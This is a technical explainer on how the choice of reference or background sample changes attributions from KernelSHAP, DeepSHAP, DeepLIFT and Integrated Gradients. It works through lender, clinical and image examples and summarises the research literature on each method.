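# How the choice of reference changes KernelSHAP, DeepSHAP, DeepLIFT and Integrated Gradients explanations

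## What a reference is and what the four methods compute

Feature attribution explains a single output of a machine-learning model. The model takes in a list of numbers, its features, and returns one number, such as a credit score or the probability that a photograph shows a goldfinch. An attribution method divides that output among the features, giving each a share that is positive if the feature raised the output and negative if it lowered it. Developers use these shares to debug models, and a doctor could use them to see which part of a scan led a network to its diagnosis.

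KernelSHAP, DeepSHAP, DeepLIFT and Integrated Gradients are widely used methods of this kind, all from papers published in 2017. Each measures the shares relative to a reference, which is another input, or a set of other inputs, used as the starting point of the comparison. Many papers and most software call the reference the "baseline".

### One prediction, two references

*Do not explain without context* (2021) uses a toy example in which a lender's model computes a score as 5/3 × wages + 2/3 × savings. An applicant with wages of 40 and savings of 35 scores 90. How much did the wages contribute to that score?

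Attributing 5/3 × 40, or about 67 points, to the applicant's wages compares the applicant with somebody who earns nothing. If the comparison is with a person who has wages of 25 and savings of 50, and so scores 75, the wages contribute 5/3 × (40 − 25) = +25 points and the savings 2/3 × (35 − 50) = −10. If it is with a person who has wages of 55 and savings of 20, and so scores 105, the wages contribute −25 and the savings +10. Both signs change even though the applicant, the model and the applicant's score stay the same.

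The paper compares the applicant with groups of people. When the group is the whole population, the applicant's wages count in favour and the savings count against. When the group is people who repaid their loans, the contributions are different, and the paper treats these as better for an applicant who wants to know how to get the credit. The first set is still valid, but it explains why the applicant's score differs from the average.

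Some notation makes this precise. Write $f$ for the model, $x = (x_1, \dots, x_d)$ for the input and $r = (r_1, \dots, r_d)$ for a single reference. The attribution $\phi_i$ is the signed share of the prediction that a method assigns to feature $i$. All four methods aim at the same total:

$$\sum_{i=1}^{d} \phi_i = f(x) - f(r)$$

This property is called completeness, or "local accuracy" in the SHAP literature and "summation-to-delta" in the DeepLIFT literature. In the first comparison above, 25 − 10 = 15 = 90 − 75. Completeness fixes only the sum, which can still be split in many ways.

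Methods use a reference because the output's sensitivity to a feature at the input itself can miss that feature's contribution. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives a counterexample. Let $f(x) = 1 - \max(0, 1 - x)$, which rises from 0 to 1 as $x$ goes from 0 to 1 and is flat afterwards. At $x = 2$ the slope is zero, so a local method would give $x$ no credit, although moving $x$ from 0 to 2 raised the output from 0 to 1. Sundararajan and colleagues also appeal to how people assign blame. When people hold a cause responsible for an outcome, they implicitly compare the outcome with what would have happened without that cause. Most models need a value for every feature and cannot represent one as absent, so the reference supplies a value to use instead.

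### Shapley values

Two of the four methods use a rule from cooperative game theory to split the total. Suppose Ann earns 10 working alone, Ben earns 20 alone, and together they earn 50. If Ann starts and Ben joins, Ann adds 10 and Ben adds 40. If Ben starts, he adds 20 and Ann adds 30. Their Shapley values are the averages over these two orders, 20 for Ann and 30 for Ben, which sum to 50.

With more players the principle is the same: a player's Shapley value is the average amount that player adds, over all the orders in which the players could join. Let $N$ be the set of all $d$ players and let the value function $v(S)$ give what a subset $S$ earns by itself. Then

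$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(d - |S| - 1)!}{d!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr]$$

The bracketed term is how much $i$ adds to the value of $S$, and the fraction is the share of orderings in which exactly the members of $S$ come before $i$.

To apply this to a model, let the features be the players and let $v(S)$ be the model's output when only the features in $S$ are "present". The simplest definition takes absent features from a single reference:

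$$v(S) = f(x_S, r_{\bar{S}})$$

That is, the features in $S$ keep their values from $x$, and all the others take their values from $r$. *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation* (Sundararajan and Najmi, 2019) calls the result Baseline Shapley.

*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) works through a case small enough to check by hand, where $f(x_1, x_2) = x_1 x_2$ and $x = (1, 1)$, so the output is 1. With the reference $(0, 0)$, either feature alone produces 0 and both together produce 1, so each gets ½. With the reference $(1, 0)$, the first feature already has its final value, so switching it from reference to input changes nothing and the second feature gets the whole 1. The model outputs 0 at both references, so the total to be split is the same, and a user who checked only the reference's output would see no difference between them.

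When features interact, a feature's attribution can differ from the change in output caused by resetting that feature alone to its reference value. In the same example, with the reference $(0, 0)$, each feature has a share of ½, yet setting either one back to 0 would lower the output by the full 1. The two quantities are equal in the lender's linear model, where moving the applicant's wages from 40 to 25 would lower the score by exactly the 25 points that the method credited to them.

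Writers often justify Shapley values by a uniqueness theorem, under which no other rule satisfies a short list of fairness conditions, such as giving equal shares to players who contribute equally. The theorem applies to a given $v$ and doesn't determine which $v$ to use. Sundararajan and Najmi object that there are many ways to build $v$ from a model and its data, that these give very different attributions, and that the uniqueness result therefore loses its meaning. The choice of reference is a large part of choosing $v$.

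A method can also average over many references, called a background sample, which usually come from the training data. *Statistical Aspects of SHAP* (2022) shows that when the references are handled one at a time, the result is the average of the Shapley values for each reference. Completeness then holds with the mean output over the sample in place of $f(r)$. Attributions from different references can cancel out in the average. If the lender's background sample consisted of the two people above, the applicant's wages would get +25 from one and −25 from the other, and the savings −10 and +10. Both attributions would be zero, even though the applicant differs sharply from each person.

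### What each method needs

*A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduced KernelSHAP, which works with any type of model because it needs only the model's outputs on altered inputs. It fills in absent features with values from a background sample, then estimates Shapley values from the outputs by weighted linear regression.

DeepSHAP comes from the same paper but works only on neural networks, because it uses their internal structure to approximate Shapley values with less computation. Its reference also represents an expectation over data, so in practice it is a background sample.

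DeepLIFT also needs access to a network's internals. It compares each unit's activation on the input with its activation on a single reference, then passes the differences to the features in one backward pass. Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje (2017), in *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences*, leave the choice of reference to the user and add that in some cases it may be best to use several.

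Integrated Gradients needs gradients, the rates at which the output changes as each feature changes. Standard deep-learning software computes these without modifying the network. The method accumulates them along the straight line from a single reference to the input. This takes 20 to 300 calls to the network, according to Sundararajan and colleagues. In the $x_1 x_2$ example, the result agrees with the Shapley value under both references, though the two methods don't always agree.

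For a linear model with weights $w_i$, all four methods give feature $i$ the attribution $w_i(x_i - r_i)$ when they use the same single reference $r$. So the attributions for the lender's model depend on the choice of reference, not the choice of method.

### The references in use

The table lists the common types, with an example of each for a credit applicant and for a photograph.

| Reference | Credit applicant | Photograph | Same for every input? |
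|---|---|---|---|
| Zero or another constant | Wages 0, savings 0 | An all-black image | Yes |
| Feature mean | Average wages and average savings in the training data | The pixel-by-pixel average of the training images | Yes |
| Background sample | 100 past applicants, with one comparison for each | 100 training images, with one comparison for each | Yes, for a fixed sample |
| Blurred input | The applicant's values, smoothed across neighbouring columns | An out-of-focus copy | No |
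| Gaussian noise around the input | The applicant's values plus random errors | The same photograph with heavy grain | No |
| Uniform noise | A random value within the range of each feature | Coloured static | No, a new draw each time |
| Most distant observation | The past applicant least like this one | The valid image that differs most from the photograph | No |
| Neutral point | A profile on the line between approval and refusal | An image to which a two-class model gives a probability of 0.5 | Yes |

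The last column follows the distinction between static and dynamic references in *On Baselines for Local Feature Attributions* (Haug, Zürn and colleagues, 2021). The distinction matters when somebody compares two applicants, because with a dynamic reference the lender has measured each of them against something different.

Zero is the traditional choice, and it makes some sense for images because a pixel value of 0 is black, which can represent missing information. Haug and colleagues contrast this with a nominal feature that takes the values {0, 1, 2, 3}, where the numbers are only labels. If the feature is housing and 0 means "owns a home", a reference of 0 compares every applicant with a home owner. Home owners themselves get an attribution of zero for housing, however much weight the model puts on it, because their value doesn't differ from the reference. Haug and colleagues call such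 attributions meaningless. That seems slightly too strong, since comparing applicants with a home owner is valid, but it isn't a comparison with missing information and probably isn't what the user intended.

Even when a feature measures a genuine quantity, zero may represent its absence poorly. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* (2020) gives the example of a model that has learned that very low blood sugar is dangerous. With a zero reference, a patient's blood sugar of 0 would get no attribution, although that level would be fatal. Similarly, Integrated Gradients with a black reference image gives no attribution to black pixels, including those that make up a killer whale.

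The feature mean avoids some of this. *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (2022) compares it with zero on a linear model of height, weight and gender. Under the mean reference, a person of average height and weight gets an attribution of zero for both, as most readers would expect. The attribution for gender also no longer depends on the arbitrary choice of which gender is coded 0, as it does under a zero reference. If the features are standardised (each shifted to a mean of 0 and scaled to unit variance), the zero and mean references are the same. However, the mean of the housing code might be 1.4, which does not correspond to any type of housing.

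Averaging attributions over a background sample gives the same result as using the sample's mean as the reference for linear models, but not in general. For $x_1 x_2$ at $(1, 1)$, averaging over the references $(0, 0)$ and $(1, 1)$ gives each feature ¼, while using their mean, $(½, ½)$, gives each ⅜. An advantage of the sample is that each reference is a real case, but the amount of computation rises in proportion to the sample's size.

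Blurred and noise references come from work on images. A blurred reference gives more attribution to pixels that differ from their neighbours, and it requires features that have neighbours, which spreadsheet columns mostly don't. Noise can by chance fall close to a pixel's true value and reduce its attribution to almost nothing, so users average over many draws. The most distant observation guarantees a large difference from the input, but *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* points out that, for images, it contains a lot of information about the original, so it represents missing information poorly.

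In *A Baseline for Shapley Values in MLPs*, Izzo, Lipani and colleagues (2020) base the reference on the model's decision threshold rather than on the data alone. If a lender approves above an output of 0.5 and refuses below it, an output of exactly 0.5 favours neither decision, so they treat it as missing information. Infinitely many inputs may produce 0.5. To pick one for a single-layer network, they set each feature to the same percentile $p$ of its own distribution, or to $1 - p$ if the feature lowers the output, and raise $p$ until the output reaches 0.5. The attributions then add up to the output's distance from the decision threshold, which a lender can use. The computation needed to find the reference grows exponentially with the number of hidden layers.

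*The Explanation Game* (2019) concludes that whoever wants the explanation should choose the references deliberately, as part of posing the question. In practice, the reference is often a software default or one chosen by the method's designers. So anyone who reads "+25 for wages" has to find out who set the reference, how much the figure would change under another one, and whether it can be compared with a figure that another method computed against a different reference.

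## How KernelSHAP and DeepSHAP draw the reference from data

KernelSHAP and DeepSHAP use data as the reference for a prediction, usually a sample of the model's training cases. Lundberg and Lee arrived at this reference by simplifying a quantity that is much harder to compute, and each simplification changed the reference.

### From matching cases to one average case

Lundberg and Lee define SHAP values as the Shapley values of a conditional expectation. When the features in $S$ are present, the value function is the model's average output over all cases that share the explained input's values for those features:

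$$v(S) = E[f(X) \mid X_S = x_S]$$

Computing this exactly requires knowing how the absent features vary given the present ones, for every subset $S$. Lundberg and Lee therefore offer two optional assumptions. If the features are independent, the present ones carry no information about the absent ones, and the absent values can come from the whole dataset:

$$v(S) \approx E_{X_{\bar S}}[f(x_S, X_{\bar S})]$$

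If the model is also linear, averaging its outputs gives the same result as averaging its inputs, so a single query at the mean is enough:

$$v(S) \approx f(x_S, E[X_{\bar S}])$$

The paper presents the conditional, marginal and mean-input versions as successive approximations to one quantity, but they are also three choices of reference. Sundararajan and Najmi restate the conditional version as a procedure on a table of training data. It starts with every row and, each time a feature becomes present, deletes the rows that don't match the explained input on that feature, so the reference group keeps shrinking. The marginal version keeps every row and overwrites the present features with the input's values. The mean-input version does the same to a single row of averages.

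Suppose a lender's model gives applicants 100 points if they have a steady job and own a home, 50 if they have only the job, and 0 otherwise. Of ten past applicants, four had both, four had neither, one had only the job and one had only the home. A new applicant has both and scores 100.

| | Matching cases (conditional) | All cases (marginal) | One mean case |
|---|---|---|---|
| $v$ with nothing present | 45 | 45 | 37.5 |
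| $v$ with the job present | 90 | 75 | 75 |
| $v$ with the home present | 80 | 50 | 50 |
| $v$ with both present | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Attribution to the job | 32.5 | 40 | 43.75 |
| Attribution to the home | 22.5 | 15 | 18.75 |

Four of the five home owners in the data have a steady job. Under the conditional version, knowing that the applicant owns a home therefore makes a job likely, which raises the expected score from 45 to 80. The marginal version leaves out that link, so it gives the home a lower attribution and the job a higher one. Switching from the marginal version to the mean case changes only the starting value, from 45 to 37.5, which raises the sum of the attributions from 55 to 62.5.

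Much of the literature calls the conditional version "observational" and the marginal version "interventional". In *Explaining a series of models by propagating Shapley values*, Chen, Lundberg and Lee (2022) acknowledge that the original SHAP paper, which Lundberg and Lee wrote, was meant to use the conditional version but calculated the marginal one because conditional expectations are so hard to estimate.

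### KernelSHAP as a regression

KernelSHAP goes through four steps to explain one input:

1. Draw a mask, a row of ones and zeros that marks each feature as present or absent.
2. For every case in the background sample, build a hybrid input that takes the present features from $x$ and the absent ones from that case.
3. Run the model on the hybrids and average the outputs. The average is the estimate of $v(S)$ for this mask.
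4. After repeating this for many masks, fit a weighted linear regression that predicts $v(S)$ from the ones and zeros. Its coefficients are the attributions.

The 2017 paper describes step 2 less definitely than this list does. It derives the regression from LIME, an older method that fits a simple linear model around one prediction, and links LIME's way of filling in features to the mean-input approximation. *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* classifies KernelSHAP as a marginal method that averages over background cases.

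The regression chooses the coefficients $\phi_0, \dots, \phi_d$ that minimise

$$\sum_{S} \pi(S)\Bigl[\phi_0 + \sum_{i \in S}\phi_i - v(S)\Bigr]^2, \qquad \pi(S) = \frac{d-1}{\binom{d}{|S|}\,|S|\,(d-|S|)}$$

The weight $\pi(S)$ is the Shapley kernel. Lundberg and Lee prove that this weighting makes the coefficients equal to the Shapley values of $v$, provided the fit has no regularisation (a penalty on large coefficients). LIME uses weights chosen by rule of thumb, so its coefficients generally aren't Shapley values.

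With three features, a mask with one feature present has weight $2/(3 \times 1 \times 2) = 1/3$, and a mask with two present has $2/(3 \times 2 \times 1) = 1/3$, so all six partial masks have equal weight. With four features, the weights are 1/4 for one or three present and 1/8 for two. With ten features, a mask with one present has 70 times the weight of a mask with five. Masks with very few or nearly all features present come closest to isolating a single feature's effect.

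For the empty mask and the full mask, the denominator is zero and the weight is infinite. In a least-squares fit, an infinite weight means that the regression must match that point exactly, which produces two constraints:

$$\phi_0 = v(\varnothing), \qquad \phi_0 + \sum_{i=1}^{d}\phi_i = f(x)$$

Software can set the intercept to the mean output over the background sample and calculate one attribution by subtracting the others from the total. With three features, this leaves two coefficients to fit to six points.

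Suppose a model gives 60 points for a steady job combined with a home and 30 for a steady job combined with savings. The applicant has all three and scores 90, and the background is a single case with none of them. Each feature alone then gives 0, job and home give 60, job and savings give 30, and home and savings give 0. The regression's best-fitting coefficients are 45 for the job, 30 for the home and 15 for the savings. These are the Shapley values, which split each bonus equally between the two features that produce it. The regression describes the model poorly, since it predicts 45 points for a job alone, where the model gives 0. No additive formula could reproduce a model made of combinations, so this poor fit isn't a defect in the attributions.

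A background of 100 cases requires more model calls. The six partial masks need 600, the empty mask needs 100 and the full mask needs one. With 20 features there are more than a million masks, so KernelSHAP uses only a sample of them, and its results vary from run to run.

KernelSHAP has two sample sizes, the number of masks and the number of background cases. Using more masks brings the estimate closer to the Shapley values for the chosen background, but doesn't measure how those values would change with a different background. Checking completeness won't reveal a shortage of masks, because the two constraints force the attributions to add up to the right total however few masks the regression uses. *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* compared several sampling schemes in 2022, using tree models and a single reference. A version of KernelSHAP that pairs each mask with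 its opposite converged fastest on datasets with 10 and 79 features. On a dataset with 280 features, methods that concentrate their samples on the more variable features did better.

### DeepSHAP in 2017 and afterwards

DeepSHAP avoids most of these model calls by building on DeepLIFT's backward pass through the network's layers. Lundberg and Lee observed that if DeepLIFT's reference represents $E[x]$, the average input, DeepLIFT approximates SHAP values under both assumptions above, independent features and a linear model. The 2017 version of DeepSHAP therefore used the average input as its single reference.

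The calculation uses multipliers. A multiplier is an attribution divided by the distance from the reference, in other words the credit per unit of difference. For a hidden unit $h$ that feeds the output, and an input $x_i$ that feeds $h$, the multipliers are

$$m_{h \to f} = \frac{\phi_h(f)}{h - E[h]}, \qquad m_{i \to h} = \frac{\phi_i(h)}{x_i - E[x_i]}$$

DeepSHAP multiplies them along each route through the network, adds up the routes, and converts the result back into an attribution:

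$$m_{i \to f} = \sum_h m_{i \to h}\, m_{h \to f}, \qquad \phi_i \approx m_{i \to f}\,(x_i - E[x_i])$$

This saves time because the Shapley values of a small component are easy to calculate exactly if the component is linear, takes a maximum, or applies an activation function to one number. Chaining these values through a whole network gives an approximation.

Chen and colleagues say that the 2017 paper introduced DeepSHAP too briefly and informally to make clear how it differs from DeepLIFT. They interpret the 2017 version of DeepSHAP as DeepLIFT with the average of the background cases as the reference. This interpretation is somewhat uncertain because the paper's equations also use expected values for hidden units, and a unit's average activation over the data generally differs from its activation on the average input.

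Their replacement runs the backward pass once for each background case and averages the resulting attributions. A network with one hidden unit, $f = 3\max(0,\, x_1 + x_2 - 2)$, shows the difference. Its output is 3 for the input $(2, 1)$, and 0 and 6 for the background cases $(0, 0)$ and $(2, 2)$.

The 2017 form uses the mean case $(1, 1)$ as the reference, where the output is 0. Its attributions are 3 and 0, which sum to the 3-point gap between the prediction and the output at this case, which isn't in the data. Running one pass for each background case gives attributions of $(2, 1)$ against $(0, 0)$ and $(0, -3)$ against $(2, 2)$. These average to $(1, -1)$, which sums to zero. Zero is the correct total for a comparison with the background, because the prediction equals the background's mean output of 3.

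Averaging also lets a feature receive attribution when its value matches the single reference. In the example, $x_2$ equals its mean, so the 2017 form gives it no attribution, although both background cases have a different value for $x_2$ and changing it would change the output. Chen and colleagues demonstrate a similar problem on photographs from CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images, using a network with 75.56% accuracy. With a black image as the single reference, dark pixels received little attribution despite being common in the picture. With 1,000 random training images as references, they received a large share. Chen and colleagues judged by eye that these pixels mattered, so the experiment is stronger evidence that the black reference hides dark pixels than that the second set of attributions is right.

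The new version is still an approximation. In the one-unit example, it gives 1 and −1, while the exact marginal Shapley values are 0.75 and −0.75, because DeepLIFT's rule for passing credit through a nonlinear unit isn't a full Shapley calculation. It can also give different attributions for two networks that compute the same function. Chen and colleagues recommend the method for debugging and for finding scientific leads, and suggest slower methods with stronger guarantees, or simpler models, for high-stakes decisions.

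They also extend it to chains of models with different owners. In their example, a bank's model uses a fraud score and a credit score, each from a different company's proprietary model. The bank attributes its prediction to the two scores, and the companies pass those attributions on to the original features without revealing their models. The bank and the companies must use the same reference people, because each stage takes differences from the values the previous stage produced for those people.

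The name "DeepSHAP" is used for two methods. *Explaining a Series of Models by Propagating Shapley Values* (Chen, Lundberg and Lee, 2021), the preprint of the same work, uses it for the averaged method. The journal version calls that method G-DeepSHAP, for "generalized", and keeps "DeepSHAP" for the 2017 form. "DeepSHAP values" reported in a paper may therefore come from a comparison with one average case or with a thousand real ones.

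### What goes into the background sample

Someone who chooses "the training data" as the reference must still decide which cases to include. Chen and colleagues trained a network on a US health survey to predict death within 15 years, then explained its prediction for a 74-year-old man using two backgrounds. His age and sex dominated the explanation when the background was the general population. When it was other older men, the attribution to sex disappeared, age counted for less and physical activity counted for much more.

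The two versions of the paper explain the physical activity result differently. The 2021 preprint says that older people are less active than the general population, so being active is healthier by comparison. The journal version suggests that activity may lengthen active life, particularly in older people. Only the preprint's explanation involves the reference group, and the attribution alone isn't enough to choose between the two.

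Chen and colleagues recommend grouping the training data by features that people can't change, such as age and sex, and comparing each person with their own group. They form the groups with k-means, an algorithm that sorts cases into a chosen number of clusters. The attributions then concentrate on things a patient could act on. This choice would work badly in an audit for discrimination, because when men are compared only with other men, every man's sex gets an attribution of zero even if the model relies on it heavily.

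The mix of outcomes in the background also affects the attributions. *Balanced background and explanation data are needed in explaining deep learning models* (2022) proposes balancing the classes in the background for DeepSHAP in clinical prediction, where the outcome of interest is often rare. If 9% of patients die, a random background of 100 patients contains about nine deaths, while a balanced one contains 50. For a reasonably accurate model, balancing raises the mean output over the background and so changes the total that the attributions must add up to. Readers need to know that the background was balanced, because the attributions then explain how a patient differs from a group in which half die.

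In *An empirical study of the effect of background data size*, Yuan, Liu and colleagues (2022) tested how many background cases are enough, using 44,918 intensive-care admissions, 3,958 of which ended in death. They trained a small network on 70% of the admissions and explained its predictions for the other 13,476. For each background size from 100 to 1,000, they drew 100 random backgrounds and recomputed every explanation.

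They measured how much the attributions varied between draws and how well the rankings of the variables agreed. To compare rankings, they split each one into quarters. A Jaccard score measures whether two rankings put the same variables in each quarter. A stricter score, adapted from the translation metric BLEU, also measures whether neighbouring variables appear in the same order. Both scores equal 1 for identical rankings.

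| Background size | Variance, age | Variance, platelet count | Same quarter (Jaccard) | Same order (BLEU) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 153.3 | 325.3 | 0.868 | 0.432 |
| 500 | 22.2 | 49.5 | 0.904 | 0.557 |
| 1,000 | 11.2 | 23.2 | 0.924 | 0.644 |

Averaging over ten times as many independent cases should cut the variance about tenfold. The actual reductions ranged from 5-fold for heart rate to 23-fold for sodium. If the variances are sums over all 13,476 patients, as in the paper's formula, the attribution to age typically differed by about 0.11 per patient between backgrounds of 100 cases, which is a lot for a model that outputs a probability, and by about 0.03 between backgrounds of 1,000.

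The rankings were steadier, partly because each combines attributions for thousands of patients. With 100 background cases, the Jaccard score for the top quarter of the ranking was 0.903. Two groups of five variables that differ by one member score 0.67, so most pairs of draws must have agreed on the whole top quarter. The middle of the ranking was less stable than either end. The variance figures are the relevant ones for a lender or doctor explaining one case, and they suggest that 100 background cases, the number the SHAP documentation recommended at the time, can be too few.

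The study covers one dataset and one network, so its numbers don't apply directly to others. Yuan and colleagues recommend using as large a background as is practical. Chen and colleagues found that 1,000 cases gave consistent attributions in their experiments, and they advise repeating the explanation with several backgrounds to check. This check detects only sampling noise, because 1,000 cases from the wrong population will also give consistent attributions, measured against the wrong reference.

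Users can summarise a background that is too large to run in full. *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* advises random sampling when the background is large and k-means when it is small, to cover the data better. If the software uses the cluster centres themselves as references, each reference is an average of the cases in its cluster. A single cluster gives the mean case from the end of Lundberg and Lee's chain, and as many clusters as cases gives the full sample. Any number in between is faster than the full sample, but the references lose some of the realism of actual cases.

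### Marginal or conditional filling

All of these choices concern marginal filling, which ignores how features depend on one another. If a model uses weight and body mass index, KernelSHAP may combine one person's weight of 50 kg with another's index of 45, which describes an adult about 105 cm tall. *Shapley explainability on the data manifold* (2020) objects that such splicing would be justified only if all features were independent. The model had no training data like this to constrain its outputs, so two models that agree on every realistic person could receive different attributions. DeepSHAP runs the network only on real cases, but the values it approximates are also defined by marginal filling.

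Aas, Jullum and Løland (2019), in *Explaining individual predictions when features are dependent*, warn that KernelSHAP's independence assumption "may give very wrong explanations", even for a linear model, and they extend the method to dependent features. A linear model follows the same formula away from the data as near it, so "wrong" here means far from the conditional Shapley values. The criticism therefore depends on accepting those values as the target.

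One reason to reject conditional filling is that it can give credit to features the model doesn't use. Suppose the lender drops the home bonus, so that a steady job earns 50 points and nothing else matters. With the same ten past applicants, marginal filling gives the job 25 points and the home 0. Conditional filling gives the job 17.5 and the home 7.5, because home owners in the data usually have jobs. In a linear model of diabetes progression that used three of ten features, Sundararajan and Najmi found that conditional filling gave non-zero attributions to the other seven.

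They argue that this could mislead a fairness check, since a feature that the developers deliberately excluded might appear to influence the decision. *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions*, however, says the same behaviour can help detect a model that relies on a protected characteristic through correlated features.

Marginal filling shows whether the model's formula uses a feature, while conditional filling is more informative about whether the model's outputs vary with that feature in the population.

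The same survey lists *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (2019) among the defences of marginal filling. In the causal interpretation the survey describes, marginal filling intervenes on the numbers that enter the model, not on the people those numbers represent. Although a person's index can't change while their weight stays the same, a computer can change the index alone, and doing so isolates what the model does with each number.

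Conditional filling is also hard to do in practice. If every value in the explained input is unique in the training data, fixing any one feature to its value leaves only the input's own row. The first feature fixed in each order then receives the whole difference between the input's prediction and the mean prediction, and averaging over the orders gives all features equal attributions, whatever the model does. Sundararajan and Najmi tried accepting near matches instead, but the attributions changed with how close a match had to be.

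Other researchers estimate the conditional distributions with a fitted model. One approach from Aas and colleagues assumes a particular statistical distribution. *Shapley explainability on the data manifold* describes two others: training a generative model to supply realistic values for the absent features, or training a second predictor to estimate the original model's expected output when features are missing. Users can't easily check the results because the true conditional expectations are rarely known. In 2022, *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* reported no known conditional method designed specifically for deep networks.

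*Causal Shapley Values* (2020) instead uses knowledge of which features cause which. If a steady job helps people buy homes, the job gets credit for its direct effect on the score and for its indirect effect through home ownership. This method needs a causal diagram of the features. Chen and colleagues point out that such a diagram is generally unknown or requires substantial expertise to draw.

The disagreement continues, and in 2026 Sarpong and Commey wrote that the value function is often the most consequential choice in Shapley-based attribution. People who use KernelSHAP or DeepSHAP with marginal filling can partly address the problem through their choice of background sample. Chen and colleagues suggest that references from a similar group could produce fewer impossible hybrids, because an older man's values combine more plausibly with those of other older men. However, the features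 that define the group then lose most of their attribution, as in the mortality example.

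## How DeepLIFT and Integrated Gradients use a reference the user chooses

DeepLIFT and Integrated Gradients explain a prediction by comparing it with the model's output on a single reference input that the user chooses. The reference can be any input, such as a black image, a healthy patient's data or random noise, and the attributions will sum to the difference between the two outputs. Checking the sum therefore can't reveal a poor reference, so users have to rely on advice, convention or their own reasons to choose one.

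### DeepLIFT and the Rescale rule

A neural network passes its input through layers of units. Each unit takes a weighted sum of the numbers from the layer before and usually applies a nonlinear function to it. A common choice is the ReLU, $\max(0, z)$, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero.

DeepLIFT explains a prediction in four steps:

1. Run the reference through the network and record every unit's activation.
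2. Do the same with the input, and subtract to get each unit's difference from its reference activation.
3. Work backwards from the output to find each unit's multiplier, its credit per unit of difference.
4. Multiply each feature's multiplier by $x_i - r_i$ to get its attribution.

The user chooses reference values only for the features, and running the network on them gives a reference value for every hidden unit. DeepLIFT chains multipliers as DeepSHAP does. For a weighted sum, the multiplier is the weight. Nonlinear functions need a separate rule, and Shrikumar and colleagues give two.

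The Rescale rule divides the change in a unit's output by the change in its input. If the unit turns $z$ into $g(z)$ and its reference input is $z^0$, the multiplier is

$$m = \frac{g(z) - g(z^0)}{z - z^0}$$

When $z$ is very close to $z^0$, DeepLIFT uses the gradient instead, to avoid dividing by almost nothing.

This rule works for the function from the start of the report, $f(x) = 1 - \max(0, 1 - x)$, even though its slope at $x = 2$ is zero. As $x$ goes from a reference of 0 to 2, the ReLU's input falls from 1 to −1 and its output falls from 1 to 0. The multiplier is therefore ½, and $x$ gets ½ × 2 = 1, which is the whole change in $f$.

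Rescale also avoids sudden jumps in credit near a threshold. Suppose a unit outputs $\max(0, x - 10)$ and $x$ is 10.1, so the output is 0.1. Multiplying the gradient by the input, an older method that implicitly uses a reference of zero, credits $x$ with 10.1 and the constant with −10, but at $x = 9.9$ it credits both with zero. Rescale with a reference of 0 credits $x$ with 0.1 when $x$ is 10.1, and this credit shrinks smoothly to zero as $x$ falls to 10.

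### The lower of two ratings

Suppose a lender's score is the lower of two ratings, $x_1$ for income and $x_2$ for savings. A network can compute it as

$$\min(x_1, x_2) = x_1 - \max(0,\, x_1 - x_2)$$

An applicant with ratings of (2, 1) scores 1, and a reference person with ratings of (0, 0) scores 0.

The ReLU's input, $x_1 - x_2$, rises from 0 to 1, with income contributing +2 and savings −1. The ReLU's output also rises from 0 to 1, so the Rescale multiplier is 1 and both contributions pass through unchanged. The network then subtracts the ReLU's output from $x_1$, so income's final contribution is 2 − 2 = 0 and savings' is 0 − (−1) = 1.

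Shrikumar and colleagues call this result misleading because the score depends on both ratings. A savings rating of 1 would have done nothing for an applicant whose income rating was 0. They designed the RevealCancel rule for such cases. It separates the positive contributions to a unit's input, $\Delta z^+$, from the negative ones, $\Delta z^-$, and calculates what each group does with and without the other:

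$$\Delta y^+ = \tfrac12\bigl[g(z^0 + \Delta z^+) - g(z^0)\bigr] + \tfrac12\bigl[g(z^0 + \Delta z^- + \Delta z^+) - g(z^0 + \Delta z^-)\bigr]$$

$$\Delta y^- = \tfrac12\bigl[g(z^0 + \Delta z^-) - g(z^0)\bigr] + \tfrac12\bigl[g(z^0 + \Delta z^+ + \Delta z^-) - g(z^0 + \Delta z^+)\bigr]$$

The multipliers are then $\Delta y^+/\Delta z^+$ for the positive group and $\Delta y^-/\Delta z^-$ for the negative group. This is the same Shapley calculation as for Ann and Ben, with the two groups of contributions as the players.

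In the lender's network, $\Delta z^+$ is 2 and $\Delta z^-$ is −1. The positive group raises the ReLU's output by 2 if it comes first and by 1 if it comes second, so $\Delta y^+$ is the average, 1.5. The negative group changes the output by 0 if it comes first and by −1 if it comes second, so $\Delta y^-$ is −0.5. Income gets 2 − 1.5 = 0.5 and savings gets 0 − (−0.5) = 0.5. The exact Shapley values are also 0.5 each, since either rating alone leaves the score at 0 and the two together raise it to 1.

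Shrikumar and colleagues found the same result in simulated DNA. They generated 200-letter sequences, inserted up to three copies of the short patterns that the proteins GATA1 and TAL1 bind to, and trained a network to recognise which patterns were present. For the task of detecting sequences that contained both, Rescale and Integrated Gradients sometimes gave TAL1 patterns no positive attribution, although the answer depended on them.

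Using RevealCancel in the network's last hidden layer fixed this, but using it in every layer added noise. Shrikumar and colleagues kept Rescale for the early layers because they think these layers act as pattern detectors, so whatever fails to activate them is probably noise and should get no credit. DeepLIFT users therefore choose a rule as well as a reference, though the versions in the SHAP and Captum libraries have offered only Rescale.

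### Integrated Gradients

Integrated Gradients moves from the reference to the input in a straight line, changing every feature at once and in proportion:

$$\phi_i = (x_i - r_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\bigl(r + \alpha(x - r)\bigr)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

The integral is the average gradient for feature $i$ along the line, and the factor in front is the distance that the feature travels.

For the lender's applicant, the line from (0, 0) to (2, 1) passes through points such as (1, ½). Savings is the lower rating at every point after (0, 0), so raising savings would raise the score and raising income would not. Integrated Gradients therefore gives savings 1 and income 0, as Rescale does.

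Sundararajan and colleagues consider the same function and write that it seems "somewhat subjective" to prefer this answer or the even split. That seems right, since neither answer is wrong about the model. The (0, 1) answer shows which rating held the score down while both were rising together, and the (½, ½) answer shows what happens when the ratings switch from reference to input one at a time. But it would be wrong to read income's 0 as meaning that income doesn't matter.

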